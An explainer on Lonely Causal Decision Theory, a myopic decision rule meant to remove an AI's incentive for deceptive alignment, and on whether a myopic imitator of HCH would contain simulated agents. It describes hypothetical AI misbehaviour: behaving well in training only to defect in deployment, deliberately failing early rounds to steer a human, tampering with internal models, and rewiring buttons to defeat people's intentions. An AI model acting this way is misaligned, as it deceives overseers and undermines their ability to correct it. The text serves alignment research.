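# Simulated agents inside a myopic AI system's own computation

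## Myopic agents, causal diagrams and imitating HCH

In AI safety research, a myopic agent is a system designed to ignore some consequences of its actions, such as those that come later or those that depend on how other agents respond. Researchers became interested in these systems because many of the worst things an AI system might do to people, especially deception, help the system achieve its goals only through such consequences.

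A difficulty arises when the system has to reason about people. Suppose it predicts a particular doctor's answer to a medical question by running a detailed model of the doctor, and its decision rule treats the choices of agents as things it cannot influence. The real doctor is plainly an agent. The rule also has to specify whether the modelled doctor counts as one, because the system can change the modelled doctor's answer when it chooses how much of the doctor's memory to include, where to take a shortcut and when to stop the run.

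Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed a rule of this kind in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). LCDT stands for Lonely Causal Decision Theory, which is roughly causal decision theory with the agent's influence on every other decision deleted. The problem with modelled agents came up in the comments below the post, mostly in an exchange between Hubinger and Joe Collman. Following it requires some familiarity with myopia, causal diagrams and an imaginary institution called HCH.

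### Myopia as a stand-in for "not deceptive"

Hubinger had set out this sense of myopia two years earlier, posting as evhub (2019), in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*. He described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the current question. His worry was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. A model has reason to do this only if it gains from cooperating first and defecting afterwards, and a myopic agent does not. Hubinger did not think myopia was enough for safety, because the task must also be safe to do well and the designers still need some other protection against a model that has simply learned the wrong goal.

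Shimi and Hubinger give two reasons for not forbidding deception directly. First, nobody has a good definition of deception, and one precise enough to catch every trick would need so much detail about what people want that writing it would nearly amount to solving the alignment problem. Second, even with a definition, detecting deception is harder than deceiving. For example, an AI painter can probably find an obscure picture to copy more easily than its overseers can find out that it copied one. Shimi and Hubinger therefore look for an "overapproximation", a property that rules out deception along with a good deal else. Myopia is such a property, and it would also rule out plenty of honest and useful work that depends on foresight or on influencing people.

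Myopia can mean giving no weight to the future. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) treats it more broadly, as one case of optimising through some channels of influence while ignoring others. His most everyday example is belief, where hardly anyone would call this selectivity a defect. When a belief and the world disagree, a good predictor changes the belief and leaves the world alone, although changing the world would also remove the disagreement.

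LCDT also ignores a channel. An LCDT agent may plan years ahead as long as no other agent lies on the causal path between its action and the result. One commenter on the LCDT post found "myopia" misleading for this reason and was offered "selective myopia" and "agent myopia" as alternatives. The complaint seems fair, though the argument doesn't depend on the label.

In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Mark Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic training, which concerns how a system learns, from myopic cognition, which concerns how it reasons. Developers can reward a system only for its present answer and still end up with one that plans ahead. They therefore need a description of the reasoning itself, and a decision theory is one way to give it.

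### How causal decision theory scores an action

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Its usual formal tool is the causal diagram, in which each node stands for a variable and each arrow for a direct causal influence. A decision node stands for an agent's choice, a utility node for what the agent is trying to maximise, and other nodes for facts about the world.

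*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three nodes: the post a recommendation system chooses to show a user (the decision), the user's opinion, and whether the user clicks (the utility). An arrow runs from post to opinion because the post affects the user's opinion. Arrows run from both post and opinion to click because together they determine whether the user clicks.

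This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the scoring. Suppose the system can show a political or an apolitical post, political posts tend to polarise people, and polarised people click more on everything.

| Post shown | Chance that the user becomes polarised | Chance of a click if polarised | Chance of a click if not | Overall chance of a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 60% | 70% | 30% | 54% |
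| Apolitical | 10% | 80% | 40% | 44% |

To score the political post, CDT sets the decision node to "political", calculates the effect on the user's opinion, and averages the clicks: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The apolitical post scores 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44, so CDT picks the political post.

Whatever the user's opinion, though, the apolitical post is more attractive by ten percentage points. The political post wins only because of its effect on the user's opinion. A system that left out the arrow from post to opinion would choose the apolitical post, however likely it thought the user was to be polarised. Designers of a myopic decision rule want this kind of change in behaviour.

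MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the CDT score of an action d as

E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

Here U is the utility, D is the decision and Obs is what the agent has observed before deciding. "do(D = d)" means that the agent calculates as if something outside it had set the decision to d. In the diagram, this removes all arrows into the agent's decision node and keeps all arrows out of it.

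Newcomb's problem illustrates the effect of that cut. A predictor with a 99 per cent record has put a million dollars in a closed box if and only if it expected you to take that box alone. You may also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Your choice is good evidence about what is in the closed box but has no effect on it, so an agent using CDT takes both boxes. An evidential decision theorist, who treats the choice as evidence, takes only the closed one. A CDT agent thus already ignores what its choice reveals about the past, but it still takes into account everything the choice will cause, including by changing people's minds.

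Whoever draws a causal diagram has to choose which nodes count as decisions. Everitt and colleagues draw the user's opinion as an ordinary variable rather than a decision, although a person is forming it. A footnote in an earlier paper from Everitt's group, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), links plain causal graphs to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's physical stance, which predicts a thing from its mechanism, and diagrams with decision nodes to his intentional stance, which predicts it from its beliefs and goals. The same human can appear in either kind of diagram. Shimi and Hubinger avoid the choice in their test problems by assuming that each problem specifies which nodes are agents' decisions. These labels hardly matter for CDT, which traces effects through a person the same way it does through a thermostat, but the results of a rule that treats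 agents differently from everything else depend mostly on them.

### HCH and the hope of imitating it

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

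If every Hugh passed his question on, no question would ever get answered. A commenter, Vaniver, explained how a sensible Hugh would use the machine. Asked to prove a conjecture, he sees that he could do it given three smaller results, and he asks the machine about each one separately. The Hugh who receives the first of these questions may split it again. Eventually a Hugh gets a question he can answer outright, and each answer goes back to the Hugh who asked for it. Christiano conceded that if the chain of questions never ends, more than one pattern of answers fits the definition, and some of these patterns may be bad.

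Nobody has settled how capable HCH would be, and the case for it as a route to very capable AI depends on the answer. Another commenter proposed a limited version with ten levels, in which each person has one day to think and can ask ten questions, for a total of about 1.1 billion person-days. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to roughly general relativity, with some extra help in passing information around, but said most people were less optimistic. The commenter was also less optimistic, and replied that a day is not long enough for anyone to become fluent in calculus.

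The case for safety is that everyone in the tree is a human of known character. Christiano regarded HCH as the best precise specification he had of "a human's enlightened judgment". If the human is prudent and wise, HCH's answers should be ones he would endorse after long reflection. Christiano saw some tension between safety and capability, because a more guarded human makes the tree safer but less capable.

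Nobody can run HCH itself, because it requires unlimited copies of one person, each of whom must wait, frozen, while the copies below finish their work. The substitute is an imitator, a system whose only goal is to output what its target, here HCH, would output. Christiano distinguishes a predictor of what a human would say after consulting that same predictor, which is easier to make, from a predictor of HCH itself, which would generally predict better. Shimi and Hubinger's imitator is of the second kind. It has a model of HCH and picks the output that HCH would most probably give. They argue that if the model is faithful and HCH comes close to enlightened judgement, the imitator will not deceive its operators and will accept correction from them.

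The imitator has to be myopic for this to work. In a comment under his 2019 post, Hubinger considered a model trained to predict a human who can consult the model. If the model optimizes for future as well as present accuracy, it has a reason to output a blank string, because a human who gets no help is easier to predict than one with a clever assistant. Xu and Hubinger have a similar case, in which the imitator gives a person a simple plan because a person carrying out a simple plan is easy to imitate. In both cases the system gives up accuracy or usefulness now to make later predictions easier. A myopic imitator only tries to match the human on the current question, so Hubinger thought myopia would make the system more capable in this setting. By contrast, he expected myopia to make a system much less capable in value learning, where the system tries to learn what people want and act on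 it.

### The imitator's aim and the aims of those it imitates

One reader of the LCDT post thought the idea of a myopic imitator of HCH was inconsistent. The reader argued that the people in HCH think about long-term consequences, so a system that reproduces their answers must think about them too, and asked in what sense such a system is myopic.

Shimi replied by distinguishing the simulator's action from the action of whatever it simulates. If the target is a city engineer planning flood defences for the next fifty years, the system may well have to work out which embankments would hold, but it reasons about the distant future only to predict her next sentence. Whether her plan would succeed doesn't affect how well the system meets its objective, as long as it produces the sentence she would have. The system also has no reason to alter today's sentence to make tomorrow's easier to predict.

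Shimi claimed that a faithful imitator adds no deception of its own and has no motive to hide how it arrived at its prediction. It would still output a lie if its target would lie, so safety depends on the choice of target. Shimi was less convinced than Hubinger that HCH would be free of deception. Another commenter feared that small errors in the model of one human would grow as the model consulted itself, level after level. Collman thought this might be manageable if the model is not overconfident about its own accuracy.

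The separation of aims answers the charge of inconsistency, but it concerns only what the imitator is trying to achieve. An imitator with an unobjectionable aim still has to choose how to carry out its computation. If that computation contains a working model of the engineer, or of a thousand Hughs, the imitator's choices about memory, shortcuts and stopping times affect the simulated engineer or Hughs.

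If the modelled humans count as agents, the decision rule makes the imitator ignore the effects its adjustments have through them, so it can no longer determine which adjustments would improve its prediction. If they do not count as agents, the imitator can influence them in any way that raises its score, such as by making them easier to predict. The rule was meant to prevent this kind of influence over agents.

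## How Lonely Causal Decision Theory cuts influence on other agents

LCDT uses the same causal diagrams as CDT but edits them before the agent chooses. It removes the agent's influence on any node tagged as an agent's decision and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged.

### The rule step by step

The definition in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* is short. As a procedure it has five steps:

1. Take a causal model of the situation, with a tag on every node that stands for an agent's decision. The agent's own later decisions have tags too.
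2. Find the tagged nodes that the agent's present decision can affect, directly or through other nodes.
3. On every path from the present decision to one of these nodes, cut the last link, which is the arrow that enters the tagged node.
4. Give each of these nodes a fixed probability distribution. To get it, average what the other agent would do over the probabilities that the LCDT agent assigns to its own possible actions. These probabilities are its prior over its own decision.
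5. Score each action by its expected utility in the edited diagram and choose the best one, as CDT would.

If there is one downstream agent, whose choice is H, step 4 amounts to

P(H = h) = Σ π(d) × P(H = h | do(D = d)), summed over all actions d

Here π(d) is the prior probability of action d. The sum runs over every action the agent might take, so the result is the same whichever one it takes.

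Suppose a system can put a warning about a drug on a doctor's screen. The doctor then decides whether to prescribe the drug, which affects whether the patient recovers. LCDT cuts the causal link from the screen to the prescription. The system can still consider the warning's effect on the screen and any other effects that don't pass through a person, such as using up storage. But it assumes the warning won't change the prescription, so it has no reason to make the warning persuasive or accurate.

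LCDT can also reverse CDT's choice. In the recommendation example, the political post scored 54 per cent under CDT and the apolitical one 44. If the designers tag the user's opinion as a decision, LCDT with an even prior over the two posts fixes the chance of polarisation at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35 per cent. The political post then scores 0.35 × 0.7 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 44 per cent and the apolitical one 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.4 = 54 per cent, so LCDT picks the apolitical post. A prior that puts 90 per cent on the political post raises the scores to 52 and 62 per cent, and LCDT still picks the apolitical post.

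Shimi and Hubinger tried several other edits before settling on this one. Symmetric CDT also cuts the links between other agents, which makes it useless for modelling HCH, where each person relies on an answer that responds to their question. Nash LCDT keeps LCDT's cuts but replaces the averaging in step 4 with the assumption that other agents will do whatever leaves the agent worst off. In several test problems, this makes all the agent's options equally bad, so it has no basis for choosing.

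### An accurate model and an edited one

Koen Holtman, whose research concerns agents that plan in deliberately inaccurate models, restated the rule using two causal models in a comment under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. Model B is the designers' most accurate description of how the agent interacts with its environment. Model C is a copy of B after the cuts. The agent works out the best action in C and then performs it in the real world.

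This restatement helps answer the obvious objection that LCDT seems to rest on a false belief. People respond to what machines do, and a capable system will have plenty of evidence that they do. One commenter argued that any agent able to build a causal model would notice the missing links in this one and restore them.

Hubinger replied that the agent should know that these causal chains exist and "just shouldn't care about that". The agent keeps B and can continue improving it from experience, because the cuts happen only at decision time. Similarly, a juror can remember an inadmissible confession and still leave it out of her verdict. LCDT is better understood as a specification of which effects the agent acts on, although the post often describes it in terms of what the agent "believes" it can influence.

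Hubinger also argued that the agent would not abandon the rule. It would have to use LCDT to decide whether to change how it makes decisions. Any benefit would come through its later decisions, which have tags, so the change has no benefit in C.

Another commenter suspected that a clever enough agent would find a way around the cuts. It might notice that when similar agents did X in the past, humans did Y nine times in ten, and then do X to get Y. Shimi answered that this would be a faulty implementation, because a correct LCDT agent may learn the pattern but ignores it when choosing an action. That answer holds for the rule as defined, but the post offers no method for training a system to follow the rule.

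Holtman noted that the definition doesn't specify where B comes from or how to find the nodes that represent agents' decisions. Programmers might write B by hand, a system might learn it, or both. Finding the decision nodes is easy in a hand-written game, but a learned model may have a single node for the state of a whole factory floor, including the vases, conveyor belts and people. Someone would have to split that node before a tag could apply to the people alone. Holtman thought that even imperfect tagging would suppress some kinds of manipulation.

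He also found the prior over the agent's own decision ambiguous, because the definition doesn't say whether that prior can depend on what happened before the decision. He was inclined to treat this as a setting designers could adjust to trade off less manipulation against more effective action. Finally, he couldn't see how the post's treatment of self-modification would extend to an agent that makes many decisions over time.

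### When the prior matters

Nobody in the discussion had a method for computing the prior. This didn't much concern Shimi and Hubinger, because the prior makes no difference to what LCDT agents do in their test problems. They found that it can affect a choice only if the LCDT agent can influence some later node by a path with no other agent on it, and an agent downstream of the LCDT agent's decision also influences that node. The clicks in the recommendation example meet both conditions, although there the prior changed the scores but not the choice.

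Ignoring influence on other agents can change the choice in other cases, including forecasting, which still interests researchers. Arun's *Recursive forecasting* (2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes AI companies that ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will deploy new models cautiously. The system forecasts a race. Each company reads the forecast, decides that holding back is too risky, and speeds up, so the forecast comes true because the system made it. Arun mentions LCDT models, which would ignore the effect of a forecast on the people who read it, as one possible remedy, but warns that such remedies have their own problems and would need some modification.

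A hypothetical example shows one difficulty. Suppose the companies race with probability 80 per cent if the forecast is "race" and 30 per cent if it is "caution". A CDT forecaster chooses "race", which would be right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for "caution". An LCDT forecaster assumes its choice can't affect the companies, so it uses a fixed chance of a race in model C, calculated from its prior over its own forecast. If that prior puts 90 per cent on "race", the chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75 per cent, and it forecasts "race". If the prior puts 10 per cent on "race", the chance is 35 per cent, and it forecasts "caution". The system has no incentive to steer the companies, but its prior still determines its forecast, which still influences them.

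The prior plays no part when the agent's action cannot affect the other agent's decision. Holtman gave the example of a football-playing agent about to shoot from close range, where the goalkeeper has to commit to a corner before seeing the shot. He first thought that LCDT would fill in the goalkeeper's choice from the prior, so that the agent could exploit the goalkeeper's expectations by shooting the other way. Shimi pointed out that the shot cannot cause a decision made before it. There is no arrow from the agent to the goalkeeper, so LCDT cuts nothing and decides exactly as CDT would. Holtman agreed that his point needed a longer game, in which the goalkeeper learns from earlier shots.

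The prior also affects long plans. An LCDT agent might lay the foundations of a paperclip factory if it expects its later self to carry on building. It doesn't try to influence that later self, but it can plan on the unfinished walls still being there, because they are not an agent. One commenter observed that the agent couldn't make such plans if it always expected to do nothing afterwards. He added that this expectation might also prevent it from thinking a problem through in stages, which takes similar planning.

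### The rule on four test problems

The post tests decision rules on a set of small games. In Imitation, a human and the agent each pick a or b, and the agent gets one point if the two picks match. The human picks a with probability 1/4 and b with probability 3/4, so the agent averages 0.25 points for picking a and 0.75 for picking b. No arrow runs from the agent's pick to the human's, so LCDT has nothing to cut and always picks b, as CDT does. An agent that matched the human's probabilities would average only 1/16 + 9/16 = 0.625 points.

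In a variant, the agent can first choose which algorithm it will run. A CDT agent has no reason to change its algorithm here, but it would if the change could also affect a model of HCH inside the agent. An LCDT agent expects no effect from any change, because the effect would come through its own later decision. Shimi and Hubinger expect an indifferent agent to do whatever takes the least effort, which is to keep its algorithm as it is.

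Iterated Imitation adds an incentive to miss early matches on purpose. In the five-round version, the agent knows what the human will pick in each of the first four rounds and gets one point for each match. A match in the fifth round is worth ten points. In that round, the human copies the agent's pick if the agent got all four earlier rounds wrong, and otherwise picks at random.

An agent that plays each round as well as it can earns 4 + ½ × 10 = 9 points on average. An agent that fails the first four rounds on purpose earns 0 + 10 = 10. If it answers even one of those four correctly, it loses this advantage, and no mixture of right and wrong answers earns more than 9 on average. With n rounds, playing well earns 2n − 1 points on average and deliberate failure earns 2n, so the difference is always one point.

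In the first round, an LCDT agent's own later picks and the human's pick in the last round are all tagged. In the edited diagram, these picks have the same probabilities whether or not the agent matches now, so matching earns a point without reducing the points it expects later. The same holds in rounds two to four. By the fifth round the human is picking at random, and either choice has an even chance. LCDT ends up with nine points instead of ten. Its designers want this loss, because getting the tenth point requires performing badly to control a person's choice.

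Cutting influence on other agents does much more harm in Approval-Direction, where the agent picks a or b and gets one point if its pick is approved. The approved action is a. In one version, a formula compares the agent's pick with a and awards the point. No other agent is involved, so LCDT picks a. In the other version, a human looks at the pick and decides whether to approve it. LCDT cuts the arrow from the pick to the human. If the agent's prior puts 60 per cent on a, the human in model C approves with probability 60 per cent whatever the agent does. Both actions then score the same, so the agent has no reason to pick a, even if it knows the human wants a.

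Shimi and Hubinger admit that cutting influence on other agents looks bad, since an LCDT agent couldn't even ask someone to open a door. Holtman applied this to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. If a person in the environment gives the reward, an LCDT agent ignores it and treats any random behaviour as equally good. If a sensor or software gives the reward, LCDT may work very well, and it also removes much of the incentive to manipulate bystanders. The two versions of Approval-Direction give the same points for the same actions. They differ only in how the approving step is tagged, which determines whether the agent does the job or is indifferent to it.

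In the (N,M)-Deception problem, an agent with no memory is at one of N training points, where an overseer checks its action, or one of M deployment points, where nobody does, and it can't tell which. Defecting ends the game and earns 1 point in training or 4 in deployment. Cooperating moves the agent on, and an agent that cooperates to the end gets nothing. With one point of each kind, an agent that defects with probability q expects to score q + 4q(1 − q), so CDT does best by defecting with probability 5/8. LCDT cuts the link to the overseer, so its choice depends only on the deployment payoff, and it always defects.

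### Influence that goes around an agent

LCDT allows a system to influence nodes downstream of other agents, but it ignores any influence that reaches those nodes through the agents. Hubinger explained this to Joe Collman, who had at first thought that LCDT ruled out all influence on such nodes, and had concluded that an imitator could never influence any result to which an agent had contributed. In imitation, the score depends on both the human's pick and the imitator's, so the imitator can change the score by changing its own pick.

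This permission is essential for an imitator, but it also allows some unpleasant behaviour. Collman gave the example of a person about to press one of two buttons. The agent expects her to press A and rewires the buttons so that A does what B used to do. LCDT permits this because the agent changed only the wiring, and her decision stays the same. An LCDT agent could therefore defeat people's intentions by predicting what they will do and changing what follows from it, without ever treating them as something it can influence.

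Shimi had not considered this case. His first reaction was that it counts as open misbehaviour, not deception, since an agent that sees no way to affect its overseers has no reason to hide the rewiring. Collman agreed that the agent would not try to hide the rewiring, but noted that it would have no reason to reveal it either. He added that once developers had trained away every instance they noticed, the ones they had missed would remain.

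### Why defection should show up in training

Shimi's answer to the button example relies on what Hubinger considered the whole purpose of LCDT, which is to ensure that a system defects (acts against what its developers want) in deployment if and only if it defects in training. LCDT doesn't make the system's goals good, but if this works, developers could watch the system in training, correct what they see, and not be surprised later.

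A deceptive system behaves well in training because it expects the overseers to notice any misbehaviour and retrain it, which would change what its later self does. This reasoning fails under LCDT because the overseers' decision and the system's own later decisions both have tags. In model C, neither depends on how the system behaves today, so it gains nothing by holding back.

Collman suggested that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it would assume that its later self would produce the same output anyway. Hubinger was content with that because such an agent would delete itself in training, where the developers could see it and correct it.

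The "if and only if" needs qualification. In the (N,M)-Deception problem, LCDT defects at the training points only because it can't tell them from deployment. An agent that knew it was in training would find both actions equally good, because all their effects would pass through the overseer. It might then cooperate by chance, or because cooperating took less effort, and defect once deployed. LCDT removes the agent's motive for hiding its defection, but doesn't guarantee that training will reveal it. The disk-space example is safer in this respect, since the benefit doesn't pass through a person and the agent has just as much reason to seek it in training.

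The motive can also come back if the pressure to behave well comes from an untagged node. One commenter pointed out that a hostile party could reward the agent through a function that checks its action and is too simple for anyone to call an agent. An LCDT agent would respond to that reward as readily as a CDT agent would, even in the deception problem.

Collman accepted that LCDT removes the incentive to deceive, but he doubted that developers could ever find an LCDT agent that behaved well in training. He thought such an agent would be unacceptable for almost any goal in almost any environment with people, because it disregards its effects on them and so will accept any amount of harm to them for a tiny gain elsewhere.

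Hubinger's answer was to give the agent the goal of imitating HCH. The imitator's score depends only on the difference between its next output and HCH's, which it can affect without going through another agent. It wouldn't delete itself, because HCH wouldn't. Hubinger knew of no other decision theory under which an imitator with a reasonably accurate model of HCH would end up aligned. He also claimed that the agent could safely work out how to simulate HCH efficiently and how to divide its resources between simulation methods.

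## Imitating an agent versus running one inside the imitator

Hubinger claimed that an LCDT imitator could safely work out how to simulate HCH, but most of the post's diagrams leave out that work. In those diagrams, the imitator already knows how likely HCH is to give each answer and only has to pick one. A real imitator would have to compute those probabilities, perhaps by running a model of the people in HCH. Humans can therefore appear both as the target the imitator tries to match and as a process it runs while working out its answer, and the imitator's choices affect only the process.

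### The target and the process

Argmax HCH, the test problem for HCH, is Imitation with HCH in place of the human. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* points out that LCDT again has no arrows to cut, because none run from the imitator's answer to the people in HCH.

The same holds for any target the imitator can't affect. Suppose it has to predict how a retired judge would have decided a case she never heard. The right answer depends on what she was like, not on how long the imitator spends on the question. HCH is an even clearer case, since nobody will ever run it.

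Now suppose the imitator looks for the answer by running a detailed model of the judge. As with the modelled doctor, the imitator's choices about what to model can change the answer. If it leaves out a case she argued as a young lawyer, the modelled judge may decide the other way. One arrow now runs from the imitator's choice to the modelled verdict, and a second runs from that verdict to the imitator's answer. If the modelled verdict is tagged, LCDT cuts the first arrow.

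Hubinger made this distinction after Collman argued that a simulation of HCH would have to contain agents. He accepted that Collman had found "a real concern with LCDT", but said it arose only from actually running agents internally. He did not see the objective of imitating an agent as a problem, and Collman agreed.

The self-modification version of Argmax HCH includes arrows into a model of HCH, since the agent can first alter the modelled humans. A CDT agent tampers with them because a model that always gives the same answer is easier to match, while an LCDT agent leaves them unchanged.

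This prevents tampering, but the agent in this problem starts with a good model, so the only changes to consider are harmful. The same cuts would also remove the reason to repair a bad model. Shimi made a similar point in the comments, writing that an LCDT agent would change its model of another agent only if the task measured the model's quality without relying on the modelled agent's actions. He thought this difficulty was manageable.

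### Where the simulation comes from

Collman described an imitator that makes no such changes. In its causal model, data go into an opaque function that computes what HCH would say, and the imitator then outputs the result. LCDT is used only to decide to copy out that result. The function might contain a thousand simulated Hughs, but they would all have finished before that decision, so there would be no causal links from the decision to them for LCDT to cut.

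Collman raised this case to dispute Shimi and Hubinger's claim that an LCDT imitator should be easier to understand than a trained model selected for acting like HCH. He replied that the imitator only has to run its simulation, not understand it, so it could be little more than a wrapper around the same kind of trained model. He asked why the causal model couldn't represent all of HCH as a black box if it can represent one human that way.

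Shimi expected that a competitive imitator would have to break the human down into finer parts. He also thought a causal model would at least show which part represented the human, whereas a neural network might spread the human across all its parameters. Collman had similar intuitions but doubted that LCDT itself contributed much, because modelling one person might rely mostly on a general model of people, which could be just as spread out.

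The wrapper avoids the tagging problem because LCDT does so little in it. Something else has to produce the function, and a later critic of LCDT argued that this moves the safety problem to whatever produces it. If the imitator receives a finished simulation of HCH, choosing to repeat its output is trivial, and safety depends on whatever built the simulation. If the imitator builds and improves the simulation itself, it has to change how it will compute things later, and LCDT gives it no reason to do that.

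One possible answer is that training builds the simulation. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors, would shape the causal model. The imitator would not choose that model, just as a two-year-old does not choose how her brain develops. This fits Hubinger's view that learning happens separately from decision time.

The critic also objected to this answer, because its argument for safety covers decisions made with the finished causal model, while much of the system's capability comes from a powerful optimisation process to which LCDT doesn't apply. Training might also favour a causal model whose errors cancel out LCDT's deliberate cuts, since the combination would give accurate answers. The critic hoped developers could prevent this by also rewarding the causal model's accuracy.

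Training might not produce a myopic imitator in the first place. Deep learning tends to favour simple functions, so *How complex are myopic imitators* examines whether such imitators are simpler than deceptively aligned rivals. The analysis assumes a clean division between a world model, an "internal interpreter" and the main algorithm. That division is easy to draw for the wrapper but harder to draw for an imitator that keeps deciding how to run its simulation.

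Hubinger wanted an imitator whose own decisions continue to govern the simulation it runs. In that case, it matters whether anything inside the simulation is an agent.

### Whether a faithful simulation must be an agent

Collman couldn't see how a simulation of an agent, taken as a whole, could fail to be an agent. He treats both as functions, where A(x) is what the agent does on input x, sim_A(x) is what the simulation outputs, and X is the set of inputs under consideration.

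1. For every x in X, sim_A(x) = A(x).
2. A is an agent over X by its behaviour, meaning that its outputs on X are enough to make it one.
3. Therefore sim_A is also an agent over X.

The reasoning is valid, because two things that behave identically can't differ in a property that depends only on behaviour. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 is too strong, since no real imitator would match its target on every input. Collman thought matching only approximately made little difference in principle, and for small errors he seems right. Suppose a model of Hugh disagrees with him on one question in a hundred. Hugh might disagree with himself that often on a bad day, so it would be odd to say that he makes choices and the model doesn't.

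But someone could change the model's answers one per cent at a time until it answered "yes" to everything. If no small change could turn an agent into a non-agent, a program that only prints "yes" would be an agent. The changes must therefore matter at some point. The argument leaves that point unspecified, so it applies better to a very good simulation of Hugh than to a mediocre one.

Collman also considered restricting the inputs. An imitator may need to reproduce only part of an agent's behaviour, and that part may lack properties of the whole. Suppose X contains only the question "What is seven times eight?" A card with "56" written on it matches Hugh on all of X. Nobody would call the card an agent, but premise 2 fails because one correct answer doesn't show that Hugh is an agent either.

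This doesn't help much with HCH, even though an imitator answers one question at a time. Even in the limited ten-level tree, an imitator that modelled each person separately would use its model of Hugh more than a billion times to answer one question at the top, and would apply it to a great variety of smaller questions along the way. Collman was more hopeful about HCH doing a narrow task, where it is enough for some method without agents to exist.

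A lookup table is a harder case for premise 2. Suppose a table lists every possible question next to Hugh's answer. Its answers match his perfectly, but the program that reads it only finds the right row and prints the answer. Anyone who thinks an agent has to weigh options will deny that the table is an agent, and must then give up the idea that behaviour alone determines whether something is one.

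Collman anticipated this kind of reply. He mentioned the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Collman wrote that even if the simulation were built like that, it would be "behaving collectively as an agent".

The table would also be too large to build. If every question has exactly a hundred characters, each a letter or a space, the table needs 27^100 rows, or about 10^143, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Somebody would have to fill in the rows, either by asking Hugh or by computing what he would say. If they ran a model of Hugh to do it, the simulated agent would still have run, only earlier.

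Even with both premises granted, the conclusion is weaker than it looks. The imitator as a whole outputs what Hugh would output, so by this argument the whole imitator is an agent. It was one already. The tagging problem needs something more specific, namely a separate part of the imitator that reproduces Hugh's choices and that the imitator can adjust. Equal behaviour doesn't show that such a part exists. (An imitator that chooses its method first and answers later has a related problem, because LCDT also tags its own later answer.)

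### Simulating an agent by other means

Hubinger replied to Collman that an LCDT agent would try to simulate its target "exclusively via non-agentic means". For example, suppose the imitator has a spare hour of computing, which could raise the accuracy of a statistical formula fitted to Hugh's past answers from 60 to 65 per cent, or that of a working model of Hugh from 60 to 90. If the working model is tagged as an agent, the cuts leave its answers with the same probabilities in model C however the hour is used, so LCDT spends the hour on the formula.

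Hubinger thought this might be good, because simulating an agent without creating any agents internally seemed "a lot safer". Collman agreed, to the extent that it was possible. But Hubinger conceded that there might be no efficient way to do it, in which case LCDT would have a problem.

An imitator may be able to predict many of Hugh's everyday answers statistically, just as a transport planner can predict how many people will catch the 8.15 train without modelling any passenger's thoughts. But HCH is meant for harder questions. If Hugh would prove a conjecture by finding three smaller results, the imitator has to predict which three he would find, and his past answers don't contain them. It might find the proof by a method quite unlike his, but it would still have to predict which proof he would reach and where he would get stuck.

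Collman also objected to non-agentic means. If an imitator could represent its simulation as a group of nodes, none of which is an agent on its own, it could represent a real person the same way. LCDT would offer no protection if splitting people into small enough parts made it acceptable to influence them. He added that an imitator that doesn't aim to create agents might still create some as side effects.

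Hubinger thought the main difficulty was how the imitator describes itself. It has to divide its own decision into many smaller computations and determine which of them to label as agents. He said all decision theories based on causal decision theory (CDT) have trouble dividing nodes this way. He hoped that finite factored sets, a mathematical framework for inferring causal structure, would help. Collman thought the framework might solve problems that come only from how someone draws the diagram, but he considered his own objections more fundamental.

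### What language models can show

Language models are the closest existing systems to the imitator in this argument. Developers first train them to predict text written by a huge number of people, and the models can then continue a text in many voices. Shimi described them as simulators that can run a range of simulations. He thought myopia would be useful because people could compare the simulations and look for deception in them. A deceptive agent pretending to be a simulator would interfere with such experiments.

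Predicting a person doesn't necessarily require thinking like them. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared a good predictor to an actress who knows which mistakes a person will make and can act them out without being prone to them herself. He also pointed out that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Anyone can choose a password, compute its hash (a scrambled version of it), and write down the hash followed by the password. A system predicting that text has to work out the password from the hash, which is much harder.

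One of his critics answered that real systems have limited computing power, and that the most efficient way to predict someone's systematic mistakes is often to emulate the process that produces them. The same critic accepted that a system with a different design and different limits might predict people in a very inhuman way. Both possibilities bear on Hubinger's concession, because emulation would make agents inside the imitator likely, while an inhuman method would make them avoidable.

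Another participant in that debate suggested a comparison that could distinguish some of these cases. Researchers could ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the step-by-step version did better, some of the model's ability would come from copying human reasoning. He thought each version was better in some ways. But a model can write out a person's reasoning without having a separate reasoner inside it, so the comparison wouldn't show whether the network contains a simulated agent.

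A network that represents several characters at once isn't necessarily simulating them as agents. Suppose researchers found one internal pattern for a suspicious detective and another for a lying witness, and could make the detective's lines more suspicious by strengthening his pattern. The patterns might still only describe the characters, as a novelist's notes do, and editing those notes also changes what the characters say. Better evidence for a simulated agent would be a process that produced the detective's choices across many situations, including ones that the prompt didn't describe.

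### Far-sighted answers and far-sighted reasoning

Even an imitator with no separate model of Hugh may have to do the reasoning he would do. This point was part of a dispute between Yudkowsky and Hubinger in November 2021. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger, posting as evhub (2021), had proposed that researchers begin by finding a simple description of myopia that leaves systems powerful but gives them no reason to deceive. Yudkowsky compared this step to belling the cat, from the fable in which mice agree on a good plan that none of them can carry out.

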